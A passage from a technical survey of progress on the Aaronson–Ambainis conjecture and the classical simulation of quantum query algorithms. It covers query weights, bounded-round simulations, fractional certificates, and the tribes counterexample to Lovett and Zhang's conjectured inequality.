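Neither the notice nor Aaronson's updates explain what is wrong with Lemma 5.3, but the gap appears to come from confusing two averages. The proof of the lemma in *Quantum speedups need structure* bounds the mean of f², but the lemma requires a bound on the square of a partial mean (f averaged over some of its variables). Averaging after squaring never gives a smaller result than squaring after averaging, and it can give a much larger one.

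The simplest example is f = x₁, where x₁ is 1 or −1, so f² equals 1 on every input. But if x₁ is one of the variables we average over, the partial mean is 0 everywhere. A procedure that looks for influential variables in the partial mean then finds none, although x₁ determines f completely.

The two quantities can differ by more than a constant factor. The mean of f² is the sum of all squared Fourier coefficients, while the partial mean keeps only the products that contain none of the averaged variables. If we average over a random half of the variables, a product of d variables survives with probability about 2^(−d). Confusing the two quantities can therefore hide a loss that is exponential in the degree, which a proof of the conjecture has to avoid.

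### What was left of the attempt

No corrected version followed. Turturean's 2026 survey of earlier work mentions the 2019 preprint only as a withdrawn attempt and lists no later paper by Keller and Klein on the conjecture.

Lemma 5.2 of the preprint, immediately before the faulty lemma, resembles a theorem that Bhattacharya proved in 2024 without crediting the preprint for it. Bhattacharya showed that, for some constant C, a bounded polynomial of degree d is within mean squared distance ε of a junta with at most Cᵏd^C/ε² variables if its products of more than k variables have total squared weight at most ε/(Cᵏd^C). When k = log d, the factor Cᵏd^C in both bounds is polynomial in d.

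The assumption about the degree is essential. Dinur and colleagues had constructed a bounded function of n variables whose weight above level k is only about e^(−k²), but any good approximation to it must depend on at least a constant fraction of the variables. That function has degree n, so it does not contradict the theorem.

Bhattacharya could use this theorem to find influential variables after a random restriction, but not in the original polynomial. This suggests that the first stage of Keller and Klein's plan was sound and that the difficulty lay in using information about the restricted functions to draw conclusions about the original polynomial.

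The preprint relied on a bound for the sum of absolute influences that Keller had proved with Filmus, Hatami and Lifshitz in 2014. Turturean proves a slightly weaker bound of the same kind and notes that using the 2014 bound would double the constant in the 2026 theorem. Turturean's proof also limits the effect of disjoint changes at a single input by a multiple of d², as Keller and Klein did, but it uses neither random restrictions nor a decision tree built from coalitions.

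Bhattacharya, who dates the preprint to 2020, attributes its failure to "a subtle flaw". Turturean calls it "an elegant attempt" and says that the new proof takes a different approach. In November 2026, Aaronson said more bluntly that the 2019 attempt had proved "fallacious".

The statements that Keller and Klein announced are nevertheless true, with much smaller exponents. Turturean's theorem replaces their Var(f)²⁴/d³⁵ with a constant times Var(f)^(5/2)/d⁶. For every bounded polynomial of degree d, the greedy simulation then gives a tree that approximates it with mean squared error at most ε, provided the simulation stops once the remaining variance falls below ε/2 and unusually long runs are cut off. The tree has depth O(d⁷/ε^(7/2)), compared with the d¹⁸/ε¹¹ announced in 2019.

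## Could the claim about quantum algorithms be proved without the conjecture?

The simulation conjecture concerns only those bounded polynomials that are acceptance probabilities of quantum algorithms, so it might have a proof that avoids the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. According to *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth*, Aaronson and Ambainis suggested at the end of their paper that such a proof might come from reasoning directly about quantum algorithms. By September 2026 several groups had found direct proofs for particular kinds of problems or algorithms, but nobody had found one that covered all of them.

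### Symmetric problems

The main theorem of Aaronson and Ambainis's 2009 paper limits quantum speedups, and its statement does not involve influence. It concerns yes-or-no questions about a list of N numbers, where a query returns the number at one position. Suppose that rearranging the list never changes the answer or whether the list is an allowed input. Suppose the same is true of relabelling the numbers, for instance by changing every 7 to a 12 and every 12 to a 7. If a quantum algorithm answers the question with Q queries, then a randomized classical algorithm answers it with O(Q⁷) queries, up to logarithmic factors. John Watrous had conjectured in 2002 that some polynomial bound of this kind holds.

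An example is the collision problem, which asks whether every number in a list appears once or every number appears twice. It is a weakened form of Simon's problem, with no hidden string. A classical algorithm needs about √N queries and a quantum algorithm about N^(1/3), so a list of a million numbers takes roughly 1,000 classical queries or 100 quantum ones. Simon's problem itself lacks the symmetry, because rearranging the positions destroys the difference s that all the pairs share.

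Quantum algorithms have to be compared with randomized algorithms. Suppose a string of N bits is either constant or half 1s and half 0s. One quantum query can distinguish the two cases, and a randomized algorithm can do so reliably by sampling a few bits. But a deterministic algorithm may have to read more than half the string.

Under both symmetries, the answer depends only on how many numbers appear once, how many appear twice, and so on. The proof starts with a simple classical algorithm that estimates these counts by sampling. The cases where this algorithm fails yield two types of list that account for much of the problem's difficulty. The proof then transforms one type into the other in small steps and shows that a quantum algorithm needs many queries to detect any single step. For some steps, this follows from a lower bound on the number of quantum queries needed to decide whether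 two lists contain the same numbers or have none in common. When Mark Zhandry raised that bound to N^(1/3), the exponent in the theorem fell from 9 to 7.

Aaronson and Ambainis conjectured that the exponent could be 2, which would match Grover's search, and that symmetry under rearrangement alone would be enough. André Chailloux reduced the bound to O(Q³) in *A note on the quantum query complexity of permutation symmetric functions* (2018), using only rearrangements. The idea behind his proof is short:

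1. Rearrange the input list x by a random permutation of its positions. The answer stays the same, so the quantum algorithm is still right with the same probability.
2. Replace the permutation with a random function g that takes only R different values, so that a query to position i returns the number at position g(i). Zhandry had proved that a quantum algorithm needs about R^(1/3) queries to distinguish such a function from a permutation. If R is a large enough multiple of Q³, the algorithm's output therefore hardly changes.
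3. The new list contains only numbers from R positions of x. A classical algorithm can read those numbers and calculate what the quantum algorithm would output.

The new list may violate the promise, but this doesn't matter because the algorithm behaves nearly the same on it as on a rearranged list, which always satisfies the promise.

In November 2026, Huang, Li and colleagues lowered the exponent to 2 in *Optimal Separations Between Randomized and Quantum Query Complexity under Permutation Symmetry*. No smaller exponent is possible, because searching a list for a 1 is a symmetric problem and Grover's algorithm gives a quadratic speedup on it. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the successive bounds on the number of classical queries needed to match ten quantum queries are 10 million, 1,000 and 100.

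### Which symmetries rule out large speedups

Many problems are symmetric under some permutations but not all. Shalev Ben-David and co-authors studied how much symmetry is needed in *Symmetries, graph properties, and quantum speedups* (2020). They call a collection of permutations well-shuffling if a quantum algorithm needs many queries to distinguish a random permutation in it from a function with few values. Chailloux's argument then works for that collection too.

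Simon's problem shows how this can fail. If the question is only whether a hidden string s exists, the problem is unchanged when we relabel its inputs by a permutation g that satisfies g(x) ⊕ g(y) ⊕ g(z) = g(x ⊕ y ⊕ z) for all x, y and z. There are many such permutations, but four queries are usually enough to distinguish one from a random function, because a random function rarely satisfies the equation. These symmetries therefore do not prevent an exponential speedup.

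The symmetries of graphs are well-shuffling if the input is an adjacency matrix, which has one bit for each pair of vertices to show whether an edge joins them. Renaming the vertices does not change a property such as whether the graph is connected. For ten vertices, renaming gives only 3.6 million of the roughly 10⁵⁶ possible permutations of the 45 bits, but symmetry under renaming is enough to rule out a superpolynomial speedup. Ben-David and his co-authors also showed that symmetries built from those of graphs and hypergraphs are essentially the only ones that rule out such a speedup.

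The result depends on how the algorithm accesses the graph. If a query instead names a vertex and returns one of its neighbours, renaming the vertices also changes the answers to queries. For this kind of access, the same paper gives an exponential quantum speedup for deciding whether a graph has a certain property or is far from having it.

Theorems about symmetric problems hold for every input that satisfies the promise, however rare such inputs are, whereas the simulation conjecture allows errors on a small fraction of inputs. But the conjecture also covers algorithms with no symmetry. To make progress on those, researchers restricted the algorithms instead of the problems.

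### Rounds of parallel queries

A quantum algorithm can make queries in batches called rounds. It must choose all the queries in a round before it receives any of their answers. An algorithm with only one round is called non-adaptive. Non-adaptive quantum algorithms can still solve Simon's problem, period-finding and Forrelation.

In *The Power of Adaptivity in Quantum Query Algorithms* (2023), Uma Girish and co-authors showed how to classically simulate quantum algorithms that make their queries in r rounds. When r and the number of queries per round are fixed, the simulation uses about n^(1−1/(2r)) queries to a string of n bits. For a string of 10¹² bits, this is about a million queries for one round and 10 billion for three. The simulation conjecture requires a bound that does not depend on n. Until 2026, nobody had proved such a bound that was polynomial in the number of quantum queries,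 even for a single round.

In *Quantum Speedups Require Structure or Depth* (August 2026), Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan proved such a bound for every fixed number of rounds. They replaced influence with query weight, a measure that Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani introduced in 1997. The weight of position i at input x is roughly the sum, over all the algorithm's queries, of the probability that a measurement just before the query would find the algorithm querying i. If the algorithm makes T queries, the weights at each input add up to at most T.

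Influence depends only on the acceptance probability, while query weight depends on how the algorithm works. For example, an algorithm that queries a bit and ignores the answer gives that bit weight but no influence. A bit that the algorithm never queries has no influence, because flipping it does not change the output. A heavy position is therefore easier to guarantee than an influential variable.

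The classical simulation resembles the greedy one of Aaronson and Ambainis, but it repeatedly reads a position whose average weight, rather than influence, exceeds a threshold η. The argument about total influence also applies to total weight, so the simulation reads at most T/η positions in expectation. Once no unread position has average weight above η, it outputs the mean acceptance probability. This works only if an algorithm without heavy positions has nearly the same acceptance probability on most inputs.

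### The proof for one round

With one round, the weights do not depend on the input, because the algorithm chooses its queries before it receives any answers. The distance between two inputs is the sum of the weights Wᵢ over the positions i where they differ. Just before the queries, the algorithm's state is the same for both inputs, and the queries can create a difference only in the part that queries positions where the inputs differ. So if the algorithm accepts x with probability at least 2/3 and y with probability at most 1/3, the distance between x and y is at least a constant c. A direct calculation gives c ≈ 0.014.

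Let A be the set of inputs that the algorithm accepts with probability at least 2/3, and B the set that it accepts with probability at most 1/3. By the triangle inequality, the distances from any input to A and to B add up to at least c. The average distance from an input to one of the two sets, say A, is therefore at least c/2.

Flipping bit i changes the distance to A by at most Wᵢ. By McDiarmid's inequality, a function of independent bits is rarely far from its average if no single bit can change it much. But every input in A has distance 0 to A, which is at least c/2 below the average. The fraction of inputs in A is therefore at most

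exp(−c²/(2(W₁² + … + Wₙ²))) ≤ exp(−c²/(2T·W)),

where W is the largest weight. So if A and B each contain at least a fraction β of all inputs, then W is at least c²/(2T·ln(1/β)). For ten queries and β = 0.1, this is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. If the algorithm spread its queries evenly over a string of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, each position would have a weight of only 8 × 10⁻³⁰.

### More than one round

From the second round on, the weights depend on the input. Talagrand's convex-distance inequality solves part of this problem, since it is a version of the same concentration argument in which the weights used to measure distance can vary with the input. However, it is useful only if most inputs have no heavy position, and a low average weight at each position does not guarantee this.

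The selection function with 20 address bits shows why. An algorithm can read the address in the first round and the selected data bit in the second. Each of the roughly one million data bits has an average weight of about one in a million, yet on every input one of them has weight 1. The address bits are heavy on average.

In general, if we stop an algorithm just before round r and measure whether it is about to query position i, we get an algorithm with only r − 1 rounds whose acceptance probability is the weight of i in round r. If this weight is low on average but high on a noticeable fraction of inputs, the shorter algorithm distinguishes these inputs from most others, so it must have heavy positions too. The proof can therefore work forwards, using low weights in the earlier rounds to show that high weights are rare in the next one.

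In the simplest version of this induction, the threshold for heavy weights in one round must be smaller than the square of the threshold in the next. Over r rounds, the repeated squaring produces an exponent of order 2^r. To avoid this, the four authors consider sets of m positions and bound the probability that a round queries at least one position in the set. The thresholds then shrink by only a constant factor per round, although the sets must be larger in earlier rounds, by a factor that includes T. For an algorithm with T queries in r rounds, the simulation needs

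2^O(r²) · (T·log(1/δ)/ε)^O(r)

classical queries to estimate the acceptance probability to within ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs.

The number of rounds, r, appears in the exponent of T, so the bound is polynomial in T only if r is fixed. The table illustrates this for ε = δ = 0.1, with natural logarithms and every unspecified constant set to 1. The true constants may be larger, so only the growth is meaningful.

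| Rounds | T = 10 | T = 20 | Effect of doubling T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 460 | 920 | 2 times |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10⁹ | 5.0 × 10¹⁰ | 8 times |
| 10 | 5.3 × 10⁵³ | 5.4 × 10⁵⁶ | 1,024 times |

If an algorithm makes its queries one at a time, r = T, and the bound is worse than the 2^O(T) that follows from the junta theorem of Dinur and colleagues. The bound is better than 2^O(T) as long as r is at most of order √T. An exponential speedup on most inputs would therefore have required a number of rounds that grows as a power of T.

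### Dense distributions

Liu and Mutreja independently reached similar results in the same month by a different method, which involves dense distributions. Roughly, a random string is dense if no set of k positions shows any particular pattern with probability much higher than 2^(−k). *QMA vs. QCMA and Pseudorandomness* (2024) contains the conjecture that a quantum algorithm with few queries cannot distinguish such a string from a uniformly random one. Dominique Unruh had essentially proved this for classical algorithms in 2007.

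Suppose A is the set of inputs the algorithm probably accepts, and B is the set it probably rejects. The link to simulation is easiest to see when the distributions of a random member of A and a random member of B are both dense. The algorithm's average acceptance probability is at least 2/3 on A and at most 1/3 on B, so it would distinguish at least one of these distributions from the uniform one, which the conjecture rules out.

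Liu and Mutreja proved a statement of this type, and with it the classical simulation, for two classes of algorithms:

- non-adaptive algorithms with T queries;
- algorithms that make up to O(log T/log log T) single queries one after another, followed by one batch of T parallel queries.

Escudero Gutiérrez and colleagues added the class of algorithms with r rounds of T parallel queries each after exchanging theorem statements with Blanc and his co-authors. Their bound for this class is (rT/(ε√δ))^O(4^r), which is also polynomial for fixed r, but the exponent grows much faster. If we again set the unspecified constant to 1, the exponent is 4 for one round and 64 for three.

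The second class includes algorithms whose number of rounds grows slowly with T, as long as every round except the last contains a single query. For these algorithms, the general bounds for r rounds are not polynomial in T.

### Reading all the bits at once

In September 2026 Escudero Gutiérrez and colleagues found simulations that need fewer queries for two narrower classes of quantum algorithms. The first class consists of algorithms that query T different strings, once each. Their amplitudes are completely bounded forms, so the square roots of the influences sum to s ≤ T. This lets the simulation choose all its queries in advance. It reads every variable whose influence is at least ε⁴δ²/s² and averages over the rest.

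The simulation reads at most s²/(ε²δ) variables, because each one contributes at least ε²δ/s to the sum s. The influences of the unread variables add up to at most ε²δ. This sum bounds the mean squared error, so the estimate is within ε on all but a fraction δ of the inputs. Since s is at most T, the simulation needs O(T²/(ε²δ)) queries, compared with O(T³/(ε⁴δ³)) for the greedy method. For T = 10 and ε = δ = 0.1, ignoring constants, this is 100,000 queries instead of 10 billion.

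The method cannot simulate all quantum algorithms efficiently, because s grows exponentially with the number of address bits for the selection function. With 20 address bits, an algorithm that has to choose its queries in advance must read about half of the million data bits to have an even chance of including the right one. An adaptive algorithm needs only 21 queries.

The second class consists of non-adaptive algorithms that measure all their qubits and accept on only m of the possible outcomes. The acceptance probability is a sum of m squared amplitudes. Because these algorithms make all their queries in one round, the absolute values of each amplitude's Fourier coefficients add up to at most 1, so the absolute values of the acceptance probability's coefficients add up to at most m. A classical algorithm can pick products of variables at random, with probability proportional to the absolute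 values of their coefficients, and read only the bits in those products. Averaging the results estimates the acceptance probability within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, using O(T·m²·log(1/δ)/ε²) queries.

Unlike the simulation conjecture, this result covers every input. But m can be very large. An algorithm that measures ten qubits and accepts whenever the first one is 1 accepts on 512 outcomes, which multiplies the bound by about 262,000. The argument also fails for a second round of queries, because an algorithm for Forrelation with two successive queries has an amplitude whose coefficients add up to √(n/2) in absolute value.

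### Comparison with the full conjecture

The simulation that follows from Turturean's theorem has none of these restrictions. It uses at most (4T)⁸ε⁻¹⁴δ⁻⁸ classical queries to simulate any quantum algorithm that makes T queries, even one that makes them all one after another. The theorem also implies that every quantum algorithm whose sets A and B both contain a noticeable fraction of the inputs has a heavy position, because an influential bit must have noticeable query weight.

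However, when the number of rounds is small, the direct approach depends much less on the failure rate δ. Requiring the estimate to be accurate on 99.9% of inputs instead of 90% triples log(1/δ), so the three-round bound in the table grows by a factor of 27. The general bound grows by a factor of 10¹⁶, or 10⁷ with the sharper form of Turturean's theorem. The greedy simulation can stop only once the variance is below ε²δ/2, so its bound includes a power of 1/δ. The proofs based on query weights use concentration inequalities, in which the fraction of exceptional inputs shrinks exponentially.

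Special classes of quantum algorithms can have much better classical simulations than the general theorem provides. *A sensitivity-constrained polynomial method for DQC1 query complexity* (2026), which appeared after Turturean's proof, concerns quantum computers that start with one qubit in a known state and all the others in random states. If such a computer makes T queries, flipping one of the n input bits changes its acceptance probability by at most about T/n. By McDiarmid's inequality, once n exceeds T²·log(2/δ)/(2ε²), the acceptance probability is within ε of its average on all but a fraction δ of inputs. For shorter inputs, a classical algorithm can read every bit. With ten quantum queries and ε = δ = 0.1, the simulation takes at most about 15,000 classical queries, however many rounds the quantum algorithm uses.

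## What did fractional certificates add, and what was still missing?

Query weights describe how heavily a quantum algorithm queries each position, but a general bounded polynomial does not come with an algorithm. Fractional certificates provide comparable weights for any bounded polynomial. By October 2024, it was known that the weights at each input can be chosen to total at most about 2.5d², regardless of the number of variables. Nobody knew how to use these weights to find an influential variable.

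### From sets of bits to weights

Certificates, the sets of bits whose values alone fix a function's value, can be large. For the majority of n bits, with n odd, a certificate at the input where every bit is 1 needs more than n/2 bits. Otherwise, the remaining bits could all be 0 and change the majority to 0. For n = 101, a certificate needs 51 bits.

A fractional certificate for an input x gives each bit a non-negative weight instead of including or excluding it. For every input y where the function has a different value, the bits where y differs from x must have total weight at least 1. For majority at the all-ones input, a weight of 2/n on each bit is enough, since the outcome changes only if more than n/2 bits change. The size of a fractional certificate is its total weight, which is 2 in this example for every n.

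The total weight required can vary greatly between inputs. If 51 of the 101 bits are 1, flipping any one of those 51 changes the majority, so each needs a weight of 1 and the total is 51. On a typical input of n bits, the numbers of 1s and 0s differ by about √n, and the smallest possible total weight is also about √n, or about 10 for n = 101.

A fractional certificate for a bounded polynomial p at an input x assigns a weight to each bit so that, for every input y, the bits where y differs from x have total weight at least |p(x) − p(y)|. The average of n bits has a fractional certificate of total weight 1 at every input, with weight 1/n on each bit. Ordinary certificates are of little use for this polynomial, because determining the average to within 0.1 at the all-ones input requires fixing about 90% of the bits.

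The idea goes back to Aaronson's randomized certificates, in which a verifier checks a few random bits instead of a fixed set. A fractional certificate for x gives such a procedure. If its total weight is K, the verifier picks each bit with probability proportional to its weight and compares that bit of the actual input with the same bit of x. If the function has a different value on the actual input, each check finds a discrepancy with probability at least 1/K, so K checks find one with probability at least 63%. In 2013, Avishay Tal and, independently, Justin Gilmer, Michael Saks and Srikanth Srinivasan introduced the weighted version. They worked with Boolean-valued functions, for which the largest total weight needed at any input is polynomially related to the largest certificate size. The average of n bits shows that no such relation holds for bounded polynomials.

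### The first bound for bounded polynomials

Lovett and Zhang (2022), in *Fractional certificates for bounded functions*, proved the first bound on the cost for bounded polynomials. Their definition ignores small changes: the bits where y differs from x must weigh at least 1 if p changes by at least ε, and otherwise there is no condition. In this version the cost at every input is at most

O(d⁸ log¹⁶(n)/ε⁴).

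The proof uses linear-programming duality to turn the search for the smallest total weight on bits into a problem about blocks of bits. In this second problem, each block gets a weight, and the blocks containing any one bit can weigh at most 1 in total. The quantity to maximize is the sum, over all blocks, of the block's weight times the change in p that results from flipping it. This sum cannot exceed the total bit weight of any fractional certificate, because a certificate gives the bits of each block at least as much weight as the change the block causes. By duality, the largest such sum equals the smallest total bit weight of a fractional certificate.

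For the majority of three bits at the input 111, flipping any two bits changes the outcome. Since every bit belongs to two pairs, we can give each of the three pairs a weight of 1/2, for a total of 3/2. A weight of 1/2 on each bit is a fractional certificate with the same total. If the blocks had to be disjoint, we could use only one pair, and the total would be 1.

Disjoint blocks are easier to handle because the changes they cause in a bounded polynomial add up to O(d²). Lovett and Zhang therefore pick several blocks at random from the best weighted collection and delete every bit that occurs in more than one of them. The remaining blocks are disjoint, and the deletions usually change p by less than ε. However, this argument compares the fractional certificate size for tolerance 3ε with the size for tolerance ε, and the second could be much larger. Lovett and Zhang therefore divide the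 tolerance by 3 repeatedly until the size stops growing quickly. This happens after about log log n divisions because the size is at most n. The tolerance may then have shrunk by a factor of log⁴ n, and the proof later raises this factor to the fourth power, giving log¹⁶ n.

The logarithm does not matter if any polynomial bound is enough, because the junta theorem of Dinur and colleagues replaces log n with O(d + log(1/ε)), as in the 2019 attempt. The bound then grows roughly as d²⁴. But for d = 10, ε = 0.1 and a string of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, the original formula with its constant set to 1 gives a bound of 10⁴⁴, which is larger than the total weight of 1.3 × 10³⁰ from putting a weight of 1 on every bit.

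### A bound that does not depend on n

Agarwal and Ben-David (2024), in *Oracle Separations for the Quantum-Classical Polynomial Hierarchy*, removed the dependence on n while working on a different problem, the power of certain complexity classes relative to a random oracle. They proved that a bounded polynomial of degree d has a fractional certificate of cost at most

(π²/4)·d²

at every input, with no tolerance ε. For d = 10 this is about 247. Dividing the weights by ε gives a certificate in the sense of Lovett and Zhang, with a cost of about 2,470 for ε = 0.1.

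The proof also starts from duality and has to bound the sum for overlapping blocks. For disjoint blocks, we can treat each block as a single switch that flips all its bits. The polynomial in these switches is still bounded and has degree at most d, so Markov's inequality limits the change from each switch as it does for single bits. In the sharp version by Filmus, Hatami and colleagues, these changes add up to at most d².

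To make overlapping blocks disjoint, Agarwal and Ben-David give each bit many switches. They round the block weights to multiples of 1/N and make N copies of a block of weight 1, N/2 copies of a block of weight 1/2, and so on. Each bit then belongs to at most N copies, so it can have a separate switch for each. Turning on a single switch must flip the bit completely, but when several are on, the bit may take any value between 0 and 1. The polynomial stays bounded at such fractional values because its value there is an average of its values on ordinary inputs.

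The rule that converts the number of active switches into the state of the bit must therefore be a polynomial that goes from 0 to 1 in the first step and stays between 0 and 1 for the remaining N − 1 steps. Chebyshev polynomials do this with a low degree because they stay between −1 and 1 on [−1, 1] and are as steep at the ends of that interval as Markov's inequality allows. A degree of about (π/2)√N is enough, for example 16 for N = 100.

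Substituting these polynomials for the bits gives a bounded polynomial of degree about (π/2)√N·d whose blocks are disjoint. If V is the sum for the original blocks, the sum for all the copies is N·V. By the bound for disjoint blocks, N·V is at most about (π²/4)·N·d². Dividing by N shows that V is at most about (π²/4)·d², and the rounding error disappears as N grows.

The exponent 2 cannot be improved. Turturean notes that if we apply the Chebyshev polynomial of degree d to an average of many signs and rescale its values to lie between 0 and 1, the resulting polynomial needs a fractional certificate of size nearly d² at the all-ones input. The best constant in front of d² is therefore between 1 and π²/4 (about 2.47).

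Agarwal and Ben-David used the weights to study random restrictions. Suppose a polynomial of degree at most N^(1/3) approximates a yes-or-no function of N bits, possibly defined on only some inputs, and a random restriction leaves each bit free with probability N^(−10/11). With high probability, a shallow decision tree then computes the restricted function on nearly all inputs, and the failure rate falls exponentially with a power of the tree's depth. They adapted the proof of a similar result for quantum algorithms, replacing query weights with certificate weights. They describe their theorem as a version of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. But for N = 10²², the restriction leaves only about 100 bits free, so the theorem, like Bhattacharya's, does not show that the original polynomial has an influential variable.

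### Certificate cost as a distance

Lovett and Zhang had already proposed using certificates to find influential variables, based on a geometric interpretation of certificate cost. For a Boolean-valued function and an input x, let Y be the set of inputs where the function's value differs from its value at x. The convex hull of Y consists of all weighted averages of its members, and the L∞ distance between two points is the largest difference in any single coordinate. The L∞ distance from x to the convex hull of Y is 1 divided by the smallest cost of a fractional certificate at x.

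This is because each point in the hull is the average of a random member y of Y, so its difference from x in coordinate i is the probability that y and x differ at bit i. Let K be the certificate's total weight. If all these probabilities are at most δ, the bits where y differs from x have an average total weight of at most δK. That weight is at least 1 for every y in Y, so δK ≥ 1 and the distance is at least 1/K. Blanc and colleagues point out that duality also gives the reverse inequality for the smallest possible K. For three-bit majority at 111, the average of 100, 010 and 001 is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), at distance 2/3 from 111, and the smallest K is 3/2.

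Michel Talagrand's concentration inequality uses ordinary Euclidean distance. If every member of a set X is at distance at least λ from the convex hull of Y, then the fraction of all inputs in X times the fraction in Y is at most exp(−λ²/4). So if X and Y each contain a tenth of all inputs, λ can be at most 4.3, however large n is.

Using this inequality, Lovett and Zhang proved that many inputs have a small sensitive block. If Var(p) is at least a constant times ε, then on at least a fraction ε of the inputs, flipping some block of at most O(K² log(1/ε)) bits changes p by at least ε, where K is the largest cost in their version. They argue by contradiction, supposing that a large set W of high-valued inputs has no such blocks. The point of W's hull nearest to a low-valued input x differs from x by at least 1/K in some coordinate. Setting that coordinate to its value in x reduces the squared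 Euclidean distance by at least 1/K². Since changing a few bits of an input in W cannot lower its value by much, they can repeat this step as many times as there are bits in the largest allowed block. The original distance must therefore have been larger than Talagrand's inequality allows.

However, different inputs may have different sensitive blocks. In the selection function, flipping the selected data bit always changes the output, so every input has a sensitive block of size 1, although no single data bit has much influence.

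Lovett and Zhang also conjectured that, when the variance is high, every input has a small sensitive block, with the block's size and the change in the polynomial's value bounded by fixed powers of the degree and the variance. This would have implied the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, but their conjecture fails for the degree-3 polynomial p = 4s(1 − s)x₁, where s is the average of the n input bits. On typical inputs s is close to 1/2 and p is close to x₁, so the variance of p is close to 1/4. At the all-zeros input, flipping r bits raises p from 0 to at most 4r/n, or 0.004 for a thousand bits out of a million. The abstract of Lovett and Zhang's 2023 conference version mentions only their other plan, to extend Talagrand's inequality to the L∞ distance.

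### The plan based on Talagrand's inequality

Two large sets can be as far apart as possible in the L∞ distance. If X contains all inputs with x₁ = 0 and Y all inputs with x₁ = 1, every member of X is at distance 1 from the hull of Y, and the variable x₁ is very influential. But if X contains the inputs with at most n/2 − √n ones, and Y those with at least n/2 + √n ones, some members of X are only about 1/√n from the hull of Y, and every variable has influence of only about 1/√n.

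Lovett and Zhang conjectured that this holds in general. Define the influence of bit i on a set X as the probability that flipping the bit takes a random member of X out of X. If no bit has influence above τ on X or on Y, they conjectured, then some member of X is within a fixed power of τ of the hull of Y. (Powers below 1, such as τ^(1/10), are allowed.)

Applied to a bounded polynomial p with mean t, the plan was as follows:

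1. Let X be the set of inputs where p is at most t − α, and Y the set where p is at least t + α. If α is of the order of the variance, both sets contain a noticeable fraction of all inputs.
2. Use fractional certificates to show that every member of X is far from the hull of Y. With the bound of Agarwal and Ben-David, the distance is at least 8α/(π²d²).
3. Apply the conjectured inequality to find a variable with large influence on X or Y.
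4. Show that this variable also has a large influence on p.

In the last step, if p is already close to t − α at some input, flipping a bit might take that input out of X while barely changing p. Lovett and Zhang avoid this by choosing α from a range of values so that few inputs lie just beyond the boundary. Most flips that take an input out of X then change p noticeably. All the losses are polynomial, so only step 3 was missing.

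### Why the conjectured inequality is false

Turturean's paper gives a counterexample, the tribes function, which Michael Ben-Or and Nathan Linial introduced in the 1980s in work on voting schemes. The function divides its input bits into 2^w groups of w bits each, called tribes, and outputs 1 if at least one tribe is all 1s. For w = 10, there are 1,024 tribes and 10,240 bits. The output is 0 on about 37% of inputs.

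Let X be the set of inputs with output 1 and Y the set with output 0. At any x in X, the ten bits of a tribe of 1s form a certificate, so the distance from x to the hull of Y is at least 1/10. The distance is exactly 1/10, because changing one randomly chosen bit in every tribe of 1s gives a member of Y, and each bit changes with probability at most 1/10.

The influences are much smaller. In a random member of Y, each tribe is equally likely to have any of the 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 patterns other than all 1s. Flipping a given bit changes the output only if that bit is the tribe's only 0, which happens in one of those patterns. The bit's influence on Y is therefore 1/1,023, or about 0.001, and its influence on X is even smaller.

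For general w, the distance is 1/w and no influence exceeds 1/(2^w − 1). Going from w = 10 to w = 20 halves the distance but reduces the largest influence from about one in a thousand to about one in a million. No fixed power of the influence can bound the distance for every w, so the conjecture is false as stated.

The certificates have low total weight only at inputs with output 1. At an input with output 0, every tribe contains a 0, and changing all the 0s in any one tribe to 1s changes the output. For w = 10, this gives 1,024 disjoint blocks, each needing a weight of at least 1, so the total weight is at least 1,024. If we exchange X and Y, the distance is therefore only 1/1,024, which is consistent with influences of about one in a thousand.

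This counterexample concerns arbitrary sets of inputs, while the plan needed the inequality only for sets on which a low-degree polynomial takes low or high values. Tribes does not yield such sets. If w = 10 and a bounded polynomial of degree d is at least 2/3 on X and at most 1/3 on Y, then at an input in Y the 1,024 blocks require a total weight of at least 1,024/3, so (π²/4)·d² is at least 341 and d is at least 12. For general w, the degree must grow at least as fast as 2^(w/2), so an influence of about 2^(−w) is no smaller than a constant times 1/d². The bound of Agarwal and Ben-David limits the total weight at inputs in both X and Y, but the conjectured inequality used the limit for only one of the two sets.

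### Average costs instead of worst-case costs

An inequality that used certificates for both output values was already known in terms of the maximum certificate sizes. Suppose a Boolean-valued function f has certificates of at most c₁ bits wherever it equals 1 and at most c₀ bits wherever it equals 0. By a classical result, a decision tree of depth at most c₀c₁ computes f, so the OSSS inequality gives a variable of influence at least 4·Pr[f = 1]·Pr[f = 0]/(c₀c₁). For tribes with w = 10, this lower bound is about 0.00009, while the true influence is 0.0007.

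To use such a result for a bounded polynomial p, we can choose a threshold t and let f be 1 where p is above t and 0 elsewhere. If p has a fractional certificate of total weight K at x, dividing its weights by |p(x) − t| gives a certificate for f of total weight K/|p(x) − t|, which can be very large if p(x) is close to t. For the average of 10,001 bits and t = 1/2, this gives a total weight of about 200 on a typical input but 20,002 when the average is as close as possible to 1/2. We therefore learn little about p from a bound in terms of the largest total weight, even if inputs with large total weights are rare.

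Turturean gives an example in which a single input makes the worst-case bound weak. Let f be 1 if x₁ = 1 or if the other n − 1 bits are all 1. The first bit decides the outcome on nearly every input, so its influence is almost 1. But at the input where x₁ = 0 and all the other bits are 1, every certificate contains n − 1 bits. For n = 101, the worst-case lower bound on influence is therefore at most 0.01.

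Lovett and Zhang's plan leaves a gap between X and Y to avoid inputs that need large certificates. This makes f undefined on inputs in the gap, so the theorems about decision trees for total functions do not apply.

The missing result was an inequality that uses the certificates on both sides and averages their sizes so that a few inputs with very large certificates have little effect. Averages of 1/size have this property, since an input with a very large certificate adds almost nothing to them. According to Blanc and colleagues, a bound based on the median certificate size on each side would also have been enough. They knew of no proof of the inequality, even for ordinary certificates.

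Huffstutler and colleagues met the same obstacle using a different approach. They start with a yes-or-no problem with a promise and assign answers to the inputs that violate it, so that the resulting total function is easy to compute. If a quantum algorithm solves the problem with T queries, they can choose these answers so that the total function has fractional certificates of size O(T²) at every input that satisfies the promise. The certificates at the other inputs may be far larger, so worst-case bounds again do not help. They worked on this approach for four months with the help of ChatGPT, but could not find a suitable inequality until Turturean proved the certificate-influence inequality.

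## How does the 2026 proof work?

The inequality missing from Lovett and Zhang's plan is the core of Turturean's proof. The resulting theorem concerns polynomials with values from −1 to 1 on inputs of ±1. If such a polynomial has degree d ≥ 1, one of its variables has influence at least

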